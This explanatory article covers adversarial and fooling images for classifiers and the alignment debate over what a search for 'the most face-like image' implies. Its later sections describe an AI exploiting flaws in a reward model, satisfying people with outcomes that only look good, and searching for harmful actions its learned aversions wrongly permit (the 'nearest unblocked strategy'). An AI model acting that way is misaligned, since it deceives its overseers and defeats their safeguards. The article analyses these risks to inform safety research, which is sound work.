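The result can also depend on which images are chosen, so a few hand-picked successes are weak evidence that a method works. Dujmović and colleagues had people pick the most and least convincing of five fooling images for each of ten classes. When the alternative labels were random, people agreed with the classifier far more often than chance on the most convincing images and less often than chance on the least convincing, though the classifier was equally confident in both.

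### What the picture shows about the classifier

An unrecognizable image with a high score proves that the classifier accepts at least one input it shouldn't. A recognizable image is harder to interpret. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) gives three reasons to be cautious about concluding from such an image that the classifier relies on the same features in photographs.

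Researchers built a network to give deliberately misleading pictures by adding a small circuit that detects whether the input is a photograph or the product of a search. On photographs, the "feather" output still responds to feathers, but a search that maximises it follows a different path and produces a doughnut, or even the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. An auditor who relied on such pictures would learn nothing about how the network treats photographs, but this could happen only if someone had tampered with the network.

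Geirhos and colleagues ran their second test on an ordinary network, Inception-V1. If a generated cat shows how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units as photographs of cats. Through the first two thirds of the layers, the generated pictures' activations were about as similar to those of photographs from the same class as the activations of photographs from unrelated classes were. Similarity rose only in the last third. They conclude that these pictures do not explain how the network processes photographs. The published test covers one network and one way of making the pictures, so the conclusion is broader than the evidence.

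The third reason is mathematical, and a classifier of two-pixel images can illustrate it. Let each pixel run from 0 to 1, and compare the scores 0.9a + 0.1b and 0.1a + 0.9b, where a and b are the pixel values. Both scores reach their maximum of 1 at (1, 1) and their minimum of 0 at (0, 0), so a search would produce identical pictures for both. Yet the image (1, 0) scores 0.9 on one and 0.1 on the other. Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for neural networks in general, knowing the highest- and lowest-scoring images does not guarantee a correct prediction of even whether a new image will score nearer the maximum or the minimum. Such pictures may still be a useful guide to many real networks.

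Images made with *VITAL*'s later method should do well on the similarity test, but that would be weak evidence that they belong to the class, because the method already matches their activations to those of photographs.

A more direct test is whether the pictures help people predict what the network will do. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), participants studied either generated pictures or photographs that strongly activate part of a network, then chose which of two new photographs would also activate it. They chose correctly more often after studying the photographs. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using generated pictures to find ideas, such as the arms on the dumbbells, but not to confirm them.

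### A short checklist

1. Save the image as an ordinary file, reload it, shift it by a few pixels, and see whether the label survives.
2. Run it through a classifier with a different design and different training data that played no part in the search. Note the confidence as well as the label, and compare both with real photographs of the class.
3. For a large set, compute FID separately for each class, using features the search did not touch. Treat gaps under 2 per cent as ties, and don't rely on the Inception Score.
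4. Draw images at random, mix them with photographs, and ask people who don't know the target what they see.
5. If the class is too obscure to name, offer look-alike labels and report the average agreement beside the rate for guessing.
6. Before drawing a conclusion about the classifier, change the feature in question in real photographs and measure what happens to the score.

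## Why a top score need not mean a resemblance

A blank canvas with a few hundred specks can score as a better match for the phrase "a photo of a Irish water spaniel" than photographs of spaniels do. Researchers have offered several explanations for results like this, which are mostly compatible but rest on different evidence. None covers every case.

### Training covers only real images

A classifier is trained only to tell classes of photographs apart, so its training doesn't specify the output for static, stripes or a black canvas. But the softmax divides 100 per cent among the labels for any input, so the classifier assigns every possible image to some class. The number of possible images has more than 362,000 digits. If ImageNet's 1,000 classes shared them equally, the number of images in each class would be only three digits shorter, and only about 1,300 training photographs would represent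 them.

Nguyen and colleagues' leading explanation for their fooling images was that the region a discriminative model assigns to a class may be far larger than the region its examples fill. An image can therefore lie deep inside the assigned region, far from the boundary with any other class, and still be far from any photograph. The two-pixel classifier from the section on gradients behaves this way. Its confidence in class 1 is 67 per cent at (1, 0) and 99.995 per cent at (10, 0), even if every training example of the class was close to (1, 0).

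Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed that random noise can get a high score without any search for images that fool the classifier. They gave a digit classifier 10,000 images of random noise. For 98.35 per cent of them, it gave some digit a confidence above 50 per cent, and its average confidence in those cases was 92.8 per cent. A simple linear classifier made the same mistake on 59.8 per cent of the images, so the problem is not limited to deep networks.

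Noise alone doesn't produce false positives for every class. The digit classifier labelled 45.3 per cent of its false positives "5" and none of them "8". A network trained on CIFAR-10 labelled about half of its false positives "frog" and none "airplane". To produce a false positive for a chosen class, Goodfellow and colleagues added one gradient step to the noise. This worked 75.3 per cent of the time on average, but only 24.7 per cent for airplanes, the hardest class.

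A classifier trained only on real images can avoid such errors. Goodfellow and colleagues also tested a radial basis function (RBF) network, which assigns high confidence only to inputs near a centre it has learned, and it made no false positives on the noise. But RBF networks generalise poorly, and attempts to train deeper versions to resist attack led to high error even on the training set.

Nguyen and colleagues expected a model that also estimates p(x) to be harder to fool, because it could lower its confidence in improbable images, but they had no such model for ImageNet. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a generative model of digits that misclassified only 0.88 per cent of ordinary digits but 97.5 per cent of adversarial ones. The adversarial digits were real digits with small changes, so the test doesn't show how the model would treat an image far from any digit, but it does show that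 generative training doesn't prevent such errors by itself. Dual Adversarial Training, which trains a network on the results of its own searches, fits Nguyen and colleagues' explanation better, since it extends training to the regions that searches reach.

The size of the regions explains why an unrecognisable image can score highly. It doesn't explain why the evolved "starfish" was orange and blue.

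### A few telling features are enough

In photographs, red stitching on white leather nearly always means a baseball. Suppose that one photograph in 1,000 shows a baseball. Red stitching appears in 90 per cent of those photographs and 0.1 per cent of the others, and white leather appears in 90 per cent of those and 5 per cent of the others. If the two clues are independent within each group, the odds of a baseball start at 1 to 999. The stitching multiplies them by 900 and the leather by 18, so they end at about 16 to 1, or 94 per cent. The calculation uses only these two clues, so an image with both gets 94 per cent even if it contains no ball.

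Classifying by such clues works well on photographs. It fails when a search can produce the clues without the object, as Nguyen and colleagues think their evolutionary search did. Separate runs found different patterns for the same class, which suggests that any one of several features is enough for a high score. Within a run, related classes often shared a pattern. One type of image scored highly for three kinds of lizard, and another for three kinds of small, fluffy dog.

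Nguyen and colleagues concluded that the networks tend to learn small and medium-sized features rather than the overall structure of an object. Extra copies of a feature often raised the score slightly, whereas a network that had learned the structure of a fox should give a lower score to an image with many pairs of fox ears.

However, an image can score highly without telling features. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that the geometric structure in the evolved images comes from the search. Their own one-step images had no such structure and still fooled the classifier. Gupta and colleagues' SPOOF search needed only coloured dots on black to score highly, and nobody has pointed to anything like stitching in them.

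### Small changes add up

Speckle can score highly because a classifier adds up a very large number of inputs. Take a linear classifier with two classes and an image for which it gives each class 50 per cent. The image has 150,528 values between 0 and 1, and each affects the target's logit with a weight of either 0.001 or −0.001. The other class's logit stays fixed. Now raise every value that has a positive weight by 0.05, and lower every value that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each change adds only 0.00005 to the logit, but together they add

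150,528 × 0.001 × 0.05 ≈ 7.5,

and the confidence rises to 1/(1 + e^(−7.5)), or 99.9 per cent. The individual changes are about 13 of the 256 brightness levels.

If the signs of the changes are random, most of the changes cancel out. The typical total is √150,528 × 0.00005, or about 0.02, which moves the confidence from 50 to 50.5 per cent. A change with the right signs is 388 times as effective as a random change of the same size. So random noise rarely changes a photograph's label, but a search can find a pattern that does, even though it looks much like noise.

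Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples work because small changes to many inputs add up. If each of n inputs changes by ε in the direction that raises the logit, and the weights have average size m, the logit grows by εmn. They compared this to "accidental steganography", in which a classifier responds to a faint signal that matches its weights rather than to much stronger signals that don't. They changed GoogLeNet's label for an ImageNet photograph with one gradient step that moved each value by about one brightness level. Changing each pixel by 0.25 raised a linear classifier's error rate on handwritten 3s and 7s from 1.6 to 99 per cent.

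"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also compares training on random changes with training on adversarial ones. A digit classifier trained normally misclassified 89.4 per cent of adversarial digits. Training with random noise of the same size per pixel reduced the error only to 86.2 per cent, while training on adversarial changes reduced it to 17.9 per cent.

Deep networks are not linear, but most are built from nearly linear parts because this makes them easier to train. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved a digit along an adversarial direction, the logits rose and fell in nearly straight lines. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes their explanation that adversarial examples arise from this near-linearity. It divides a network's input space into pieces on which the network is exactly linear, and finds that an adversarial direction crosses many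 of them, more than a random direction does. This rules out the simplest version of the explanation, in which an image and its adversarial version lie on the same piece. But counting the pieces doesn't test whether their slopes are similar, and if they are, small changes would still add up along the path.

The sum also depends on how the weights change as images get larger. The logit grows in proportion to n only if the average size of the weights stays the same. If the weight vector's norm stays the same instead, its entries shrink and the logit grows with √n. The logit would then rise by 0.54 for a 784-pixel digit and by 7.5 for the large image, so dimension still matters, but less than the formula suggests.

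High dimension can't be the whole explanation, because a faint change could also add up to a real change of class. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a textbook, works through the case where the classifier and the true rule are both linear. If they have the same weights, any change that flips the classifier's label also flips the true one, so the classifier is still right. Small changes can fool the classifier when its boundary is closer to the image than the true boundary is, or when the two sets of weights point in different directions. The sum therefore shows why speckle can have a large effect, but not why a trained network should respond to it.

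### Patterns that people can't see but that predict the label

One possible reason is that the speckle contains information about the label. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that photographs contain patterns that predict the label but are too faint or strange for people to notice. Training rewards a classifier for using any pattern that helps, whether or not people can see it.

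They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to average zero over the data. With two classes labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

E[y · f(x)] > 0.

It is robustly useful if this remains true after the worst small change δ to each image:

E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0.

A non-robust feature is useful, but a small change can reverse its connection to the label. The faint second pixel in the earlier cats-and-dogs example was such a feature.

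To find out whether real photographs contain non-robust features, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on images that all seemed to have the wrong label:

1. They took a training photograph, say of a dog, and chose another class, say "cat".
2. They changed the photograph slightly until an ordinary network labelled it "cat". On CIFAR-10, the total change had a length of at most 0.5, or about two brightness levels per value if spread evenly.
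3. They gave the altered photograph the label "cat", although it still looked like a dog.
4. They trained a new network on nothing but such pairs, then tested it on untouched photographs with their correct labels.

In one version, each new class was chosen at random. In the other, every class had a fixed replacement, so all the dogs, for instance, became cats. Restricted ImageNet is a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes.

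| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (%) | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered, with random new labels | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered, with fixed new labels | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Guessing would get 10 per cent on CIFAR-10. The version with fixed labels is more striking because the visible content is misleading. A network that learned from that content would call real dogs "cat" and do worse than guessing. To reach 43.7 per cent, the network must have learned from the faint changes, and what it learned must also hold for ordinary photographs.

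Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found a flaw in the version with random labels. Changing an image of a dog towards "cat" also slightly strengthens its visible cat-like features, and when the labels are otherwise random, a classifier can learn from even this small hint. A linear classifier restricted to ten robust features reached 23.5 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 after training on those images. After training on the images with fixed labels, it reached only 6.81 per cent, which is worse than guessing. The 43.7 per cent from the fixed-label version is therefore better evidence than the 63.3 per cent from the random-label version.

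Nakkiran (2019) raised a different objection in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. He made adversarial examples that raised the target class in one network while keeping the true class likely in ten others. They fooled the first network 98.6 per cent of the time, but a newly trained network gave them the target label only 0.8 per cent of the time, compared with 52.1 per cent for ordinary adversarial examples. When he repeated the experiment with fixed new labels, a network trained on his images got 2.5 per cent of real test photographs right, compared with 23.7 per cent for one trained on ordinary adversarial examples. His changes contained no usable information about the target class and exploited accidents of one network's weights, which he calls bugs.

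Nakkiran also showed how such bugs can arise when the data contain no faint patterns. His images were all black or all white, apart from slight noise, and 10 per cent had the wrong label. With black as −1 and white as 1, a simple rule could classify them correctly even if every pixel changed by 0.9. A network was robust after one pass through the 10,000 training examples. After it had been trained to fit nearly all of them, including those with wrong labels, a change of 0.01 could fool it on almost every test image.

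Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, and that fixing the bugs would not remove those examples. The evidence supports this reply, so an unrecognisable image with a high score could come from either useful features or bugs.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) questioned how useful the invisible patterns are. They built one set of images that kept only the features an ordinary classifier used (non-robust) and another that kept only those an adversarially trained classifier used (robust). They then trained networks on each set in four ways, three of which need no labels, and measured accuracy relative to training on the original photographs. On CIFAR-10, the worst of the four results was 79.1 per cent for the robust features and 30.7 per cent for the non-robust ones. Li and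 colleagues conclude that the non-robust patterns are shortcuts tied to one way of training. This limits what we can learn from the patterns about images in general, but it doesn't weaken them as an explanation of an ordinary classifier's scores, because such a classifier learns from labels, and the patterns work well in that kind of training.

In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) tried to tell the two kinds of adversarial example apart by training four more copies of a network from different random starts. An adversarial change that also alters the copies' output probably uses a pattern in the data, while one that barely affects their output probably exploits a bug in the original network. On CIFAR-10, many of the smallest successful changes exploited bugs, but larger ones mostly used patterns in the data.

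Crawford and colleagues also applied random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes, the same kinds used in the network's training. Ordinary adversarial examples kept their target label 95.1 per cent of the time. Those made by Nakkiran's method kept it only 3.9 per cent of the time, and 85.7 per cent went back to the original label. This may help explain why random transformations improve a search but aren't enough to make its images recognisable. The transformations should remove most bugs but could leave many non-robust features.

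These experiments all made small changes to photographs, whereas a search from a blank canvas can change the image by any amount. Still, testing the resulting images on other networks gives a rough idea of what the search has found. The evolved pattern images kept their label on a network with a different design far more often than chance would allow, so they probably exploit something that different networks learn from the same data. When Gupta and colleagues tested their SPOOK images on a second CLIP model, which divides the image into larger patches, the intended phrase came first in only 1.1 per cent of cases, so those specks look much more like bugs.

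### A search selects for errors

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A classifier's confidence is a fair guide to what ordinary photographs show, partly because nobody chose them for scoring high. A guided search selects images only by that confidence, so the score is a less reliable guide to what they show.

A simple model shows the effect. Suppose an image's score is the sum of its resemblance to the class and an independent error, and that both follow bell curves centred on zero. If the resemblance has a standard deviation of 1 and the error of 3, an image with a score of 3 has an average resemblance of

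3 × 1² / (1² + 3²) = 0.3,

and the other 2.7 is error. If a constraint reduces the error's standard deviation to 0.5, the same score goes with an average resemblance of 2.4. The score is equally high in both cases, but what it says about the image depends on which images the search could choose from.

Nguyen and colleagues' test with twin networks is direct evidence of this selection. Of the images that both twins labelled the same, 96.6 per cent scored higher on the network used in the search. If the search had not favoured that network's own errors, the figure should have been near 50 per cent.

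However, different networks can share errors. Goodfellow and colleagues averaged the predictions of twelve digit classifiers, each trained from a different random start. The group misclassified 87.9 per cent of adversarial digits made to fool one member and 91.1 per cent of those made to fool the whole group. Averaging helps against errors that differ between networks, but these networks evidently shared most of theirs.

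Goodhart's law doesn't describe the errors or how quickly a search will find them, so the other explanations are still needed. A higher score can also come with a closer resemblance. Dhariwal and Nichol's pictures looked more like corgis as the score rose, because the diffusion model had made most of the classifier's errors hard to reach.

### Landscapes and specks from the same kind of model

Classifiers may contain information about how their classes look even when a top-scoring image doesn't resemble its class. Two teams searched against CLIP models of the same size, ViT-B/32, and got opposite results. Fort and Whitaker obtained coherent landscapes and city scenes with Direct Ascent Synthesis, which builds a picture from layers of different sizes. Gupta and colleagues changed only 0.25 per cent of the values in a blank canvas and got nearly blank images, yet the intended class phrase was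 the best match in 91.3 per cent of cases. Longer descriptions did not prevent this. When the targets were averaged captions of photographs, the right one ranked first out of 1,000 in 80.5 per cent of cases.

The different results must come mainly from the searches. Fort and Whitaker averaged the score over shifted copies, and specks score poorly under that average. When Gupta and colleagues cropped their ViT-B/16 images to the central 90 per cent, the share that matched the intended phrase best fell from 93.8 to 4.7 per cent. The layers also favour broad shapes over specks. The starting image matters too. With a black canvas instead of a white one, SPOOK's success rate on ViT-B/16 fell from 94.1 to 35.3 per cent.

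The landscapes are evidence that such models encode more than small, telling features. The plume above a volcano, for instance, must come from CLIP's response to the phrase, since the layers are the same for every subject. The researchers conclude that discriminative training preserves much of the information needed to generate images. This is plausible for the CLIP models they used, although the evidence is a set of selected pictures. The conclusion is less clear for a classifier with 1,000 fixed labels. CLIP learned to match images with captions, which often describe whole scenes, whereas such a classifier may need only a few parts of a goldfish to tell it from the 999 other classes.

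The specks show that a model with this knowledge can still give high scores to images without the content. It can rank photographs of volcanoes above other photographs and still rank a speckled canvas above them all. An unrecognisable result is therefore poor evidence that a classifier lacks knowledge of the class. A recognisable result is better evidence that it has some, as long as the constraints, the starting image and any generative model contain no information about the class. But it doesn't show everything that raises the score. Ilyas and colleagues point out that constraints which make a network's explanations look natural can hide the non-robust features it also uses.

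A stronger search for a higher score may not help someone who wants a picture, because SPOOK images already outscored photographs. Stopping the search at a photograph's score wouldn't have helped either, because that search can only add specks, so its images are specks at every score. The search has to be able to reach pictures of the class, and to reach them before anything else that scores as well.

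## The dispute over the most face-like image in AI alignment

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. Nobody can write down everything people want, so one proposal is to train a network on human judgements until it can score outcomes, then have a powerful AI search for actions that score highly. An image classifier is the same kind of network, trained for a much narrower task. Searches like SPOOK's show what can happen when a program searches hard for the images such a network scores highest. In 2022, alignment writers argued over how much this matters, using human faces as their example.

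### Noses and boredom

In 2009 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that human value is fragile, meaning that if a description of what people value leaves out just one thing, the best future by that description may be nearly worthless. For example, an AI with every human value except a dislike of boredom might pick one perfect moment and repeat it forever.

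Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, replied that one could call faces fragile in the same way, since a face without a nose no longer looks like a typical face, yet image generators don't leave out noses. She showed eight unselected faces from This Person Does Not Exist, a website of GAN-generated faces. She wrote that almost none of the site's faces are obviously malformed, though she had once seen one made of neon green goo. A person listing human values from memory might forget boredom, just as a child drawing a face from memory might forget the nose. Deep learning works from examples instead, and she wrote that it "can learn what faces look like better than you can".

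She also argued that learned values don't have to be exact. People's values differ, probably even after long reflection, so the target is a range of values. An AI whose values fell within that range would lead to a future no worse, on average, than one shaped by other people. She saw two reasons why an AI might miss the range. Learning from a finite number of examples leaves some error, which more data would shrink. Training might also accidentally produce a system that only pretends to share the intended values and whose actual values could be almost anything. The comparison with faces is relevant only to the first problem.

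### "Wake me when"

Nate Soares, from the same institute as Yudkowsky, replied on Twitter with a short list of points, including "wake me when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human".

A generator draws typical faces, but an AI acting on learned values would look for the outcome that ranks highest under those values, which might resemble nothing in the training examples. On this view, the right comparison for that outcome is the image that a face-recognising network scores highest.

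Some commenters thought that Soares had misunderstood how generators work. A GAN draws its code from a bell curve centred on zero, so the most probable code is all zeros. One commenter gave that code to a face generator and got a normal face. (The most probable code need not produce the most probable picture, because a generator may turn many neighbouring codes into almost the same face.) Defenders of Soares replied that probability was the wrong thing to maximise. The most probable essay under a language model may be a single word, or one word repeated if the comparison adjusts for length, so someone who wants a good essay needs a reliable judge of quality.

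The two sides meant different things by "most face-like":

| What the search maximises | What usually comes out |
|---|---|
| p(x), the picture's probability under a face generator | An ordinary face, if the all-zeros code is a fair guide |
| p(face\|x), a classifier's confidence | Speckle or scattered parts, unless constraints or robust training prevent them |
| Both together, as in guided diffusion | A realistic picture, with less variety and stronger colours as guidance increases |

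Another objection was that nobody makes faces by maximising a classifier's score, so the failure of that method is irrelevant. The reply was that people avoid the method because they know it fails, which was Soares' point. This is a fair defence of what he said about learned judges, but it doesn't show that developers will build AI systems that search this way. Image makers gave the method up, which is some evidence that developers can notice such a failure and choose another design.

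Several commenters expected that a search against a GAN's discriminator would produce something horrifying, but they offered this as a prediction and not as a result. A discriminator would also be an odd choice of judge, because the ideal one gives an image the score

D(x) = p_photo(x) / (p_photo(x) + p_generator(x)).

The discriminator gives a score of 0.9 to an image that is nine times as common among photographs as among generated pictures, however face-like it is. The highest score goes to the image that the generator most underproduces relative to how often it appears among photographs. A classifier trained to recognise faces would be a better test of Soares's claim. Fooling images made for other classes suggest that he would be right about an ordinary face classifier, but he might be wrong about a robust one, since searches for images that score highly on robust classifiers have produced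 recognisable animals.

### The premises

Grace's argument has four premises:

1. Faces are complicated, and leaving out one part ruins them, as with human values.
2. Networks that learn faces from examples don't leave out such parts.
3. AI systems can learn human values from examples in much the same way.
4. An AI whose values are slightly wrong will still bring about a good future.

Soares wrote a single sentence, but with his defenders' additions the opposing argument runs as follows:

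1. A capable AI will search for the outcome that its learned values rate highest.
2. A learned judge can be accurate about ordinary cases and badly wrong about the case it rates highest.
3. Accuracy on ordinary cases is therefore not enough to make the AI safe.

The image experiments support Soares' second premise, and face generators support Grace's. The two premises are compatible because Grace's concerns typical cases and Soares' concerns extreme ones. Suppose a judge wrongly gives a very high score to one image in a million. Someone who draws 1,000 images at random has a 0.1 per cent chance of seeing such an error. Someone who searches ten million images for the highest score will find about ten, and will choose one if it outscores every real face. Grace's fourth premise is plausible for the random draw but not for the search.

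Her third premise has a weakness that doesn't depend on any search. People can tell at a glance whether a picture shows a face, so their labels are nearly always right. They are much worse at telling whether a plan will turn out well, or whether an outcome that looks good really is. An AI that learns from their judgements may learn what looks good to them, and could then satisfy them with outcomes that only look good. This problem rarely arises with faces, because a picture that looks like a face usually is one.

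The stakes differ too. If a generator draws green goo once in a million faces, its developers can fix the fault and nobody is hurt. But if a system has enough power, a low average error rate doesn't limit the damage a single bad decision can do.

Some critics rejected the whole comparison because they had never doubted that a very capable AI would understand human values. They said the hard part would be making it act on those values. Others recalled that in 2009 many people doubted whether AI could learn anything as complicated as human values before it became dangerous. Face generators are good evidence against that doubt, but little evidence about what an AI would be motivated to do.

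### Sampler or maximiser

The disagreement is now about Soares' first premise. A sampler draws from a learned distribution, so most of what it produces resembles its training examples, while a maximiser searches for the highest score.

Grace had challenged this premise earlier in her post, without mentioning faces. She pointed out that no physical system can fully maximise a utility function, because the computation is intractable. A system might reliably tidy a house by following a huge number of rules such as "if in the hallway, move north", without looking for strange new ways to make houses tidy. Customers might also prefer such systems, just as many employers prefer staff who follow rules predictably. If maximisers tend to do damage, there is a commercial reason to build something else.

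A related argument is that having a value doesn't mean searching for whatever triggers it most strongly. A person who cares about a friendship doesn't usually look for the plan that would most strongly trigger their sense of friendship, and might distrust such a plan.

The opposing argument is that pure samplers have limited use. A model that only imitates people can work faster and more cheaply than they can, but it will repeat their mistakes and won't find plans that no person would think of. Developers who want better-than-human results therefore add reinforcement learning, which changes a model to raise its score.

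Defenders of Grace proposed a compromise modelled on guided diffusion. One network would learn what realistic plans look like, a second would score plans, and the system would generate realistic plans that score highly. The first network could train on simulated plans, so it needn't be limited to human ideas.

A critic replied that guidance works for faces because faces are common in the training photographs, whereas many of the best plans may be unlike anything tried before. The critic predicted that a diffusion model trained on every kind of image except faces would give nightmarish results, or none, when guided towards faces. Nguyen and colleagues' generator, trained only on ImageNet, drew recognisable scenes, but this was a much easier test than the critic's because ImageNet's photographs contain plenty of scenery behind the objects.

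### Over-optimising a reward model

Language-model training shows what happens between the two extremes. Developers often train a reward model, a network that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answer they would prefer. They then adjust the language model to raise its average reward, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If p(x) is the original probability of an answer x, r(x) is its reward and β is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result is

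q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(r(x) / β).

A very large β leaves the sampler unchanged, and a β close to zero turns it into a reward maximiser. If the reward is log p(c|x), the formula is classifier guidance with a scale of 1/β.

The table works through an invented case in which one answer in a million exploits a flaw in the reward model and gets a reward of 10, although people would find the answer useless.

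| Kind of answer | Reward | Original share (%) | Share at β = 1 (%) | Share at β = 0.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 90 | 54.6 | 1.2 |
| Excellent | 3 | 10 | 44.9 | 7.6 |
| Exploits the flaw | 10 | 0.0001 | 0.5 | 91.2 |

Moderate pressure more than quadruples the share of excellent answers. Halving β makes nearly all the answers useless, even though the average reward goes up.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices. They then optimised answers against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model. The gold score rose at first, but with enough optimisation it could fall while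 the proxy's score kept rising.

They measured how far the answers had moved from the original model by d, the square root of a standard measure called KL divergence. When they generated n answers and kept the proxy's favourite, the gold score followed

gold score = d(a − b·d),

where a and b depend on the proxy. This curve peaks at d = a/2b and then declines. Picking the best of 1,000 answers gives a d of about 2.4, and picking the best of 60,000 raises it only to 3.2, so this kind of search moves away from the original model slowly. Reinforcement learning moved much further and followed a differently shaped curve. Larger proxies and more training data allowed higher gold scores. A penalty for moving away from the original model did not measurably improve the gold score at a given distance, so it worked much like stopping early.

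This partly supports both sides. A language model starts as a sampler, as Grace's comparison assumes, and some optimisation against a learned judge improves it. Too much optimisation produces the failure Soares had in mind. The experiment's gold model showed where the peak was, but developers whose only judge is the proxy can't see it. The gold model was also a network, so the experiment leaves out the errors people make.

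Several commenters suggested retraining the judge as the system improves. GAN training already does this, and a generator that keeps training against a frozen discriminator soon exploits its defects. Dual Adversarial Training applies the same remedy to classifiers. Retraining works for images because real photographs supply a correct answer at every round. To retrain a judge of plans, someone first has to recognise the bad ones, and has to recognise a dangerous plan before the AI carries it out.

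### Speckle and skeletons

The comparison with fooling images also fails because a picture can be meaningless speckle, while anything an AI brings about has to obey the laws of physics. One commenter argued that the planning equivalent of a grotesque face is an unrealistic plan, which would not work. A dangerous plan would be more like a realistic picture of a skeleton, made for someone who had asked for a happy person.

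Collins and colleagues describe a milder version of this in guided diffusion, where the output is a coherent picture of the wrong thing. Such pictures are a closer parallel for alignment than static that a classifier labels "bell pepper". They also suggest that keeping plans realistic would not be enough, because a realistic plan can still have a bad result that the judge rates highly.

### The debate over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

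In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that current training gives an AI a tangle of strange drives that happen to earn high rewards in training, and that these drives will lead to catastrophe in a much more powerful system. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who was about to join the AI company Anthropic, criticised this argument in an essay that compares such AI systems to image classifiers. He notes that classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial examples but can still be reliable enough for practical use, even on images unlike their training data. He suggests that the same might be true of AI systems with alien motivations.

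Carlsmith accepts that pursuing slightly wrong long-term goals to the extreme would leave a world with almost nothing of value, but he denies that developers need to build a system that does this. He thinks they should aim for AI that follows instructions and refuses to deceive people, seize power or resist being shut down. These refusals apply to actions, not distant outcomes, and only have to work in the dangerous situations the AI actually meets, so he thinks they can tolerate more error than a goal pursued without limit. He still calls it extremely dangerous to rely on them in AI systems smarter than people, and wants any period of doing so to be short.

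The parallel with classifiers is reassuring only if nothing searches for the errors. If an AI with a long-term goal and a learned aversion to certain actions looks for the most effective action that the aversion doesn't rule out, it is searching against a classifier, and may settle on a harmful action that the aversion wrongly lets through. Alignment writers call this the "nearest unblocked strategy" problem, and Carlsmith acknowledges that his reply doesn't solve it. The aversion's good record in ordinary situations would then be a poor guide to its reliability, because the AI's search would determine which situations test it.
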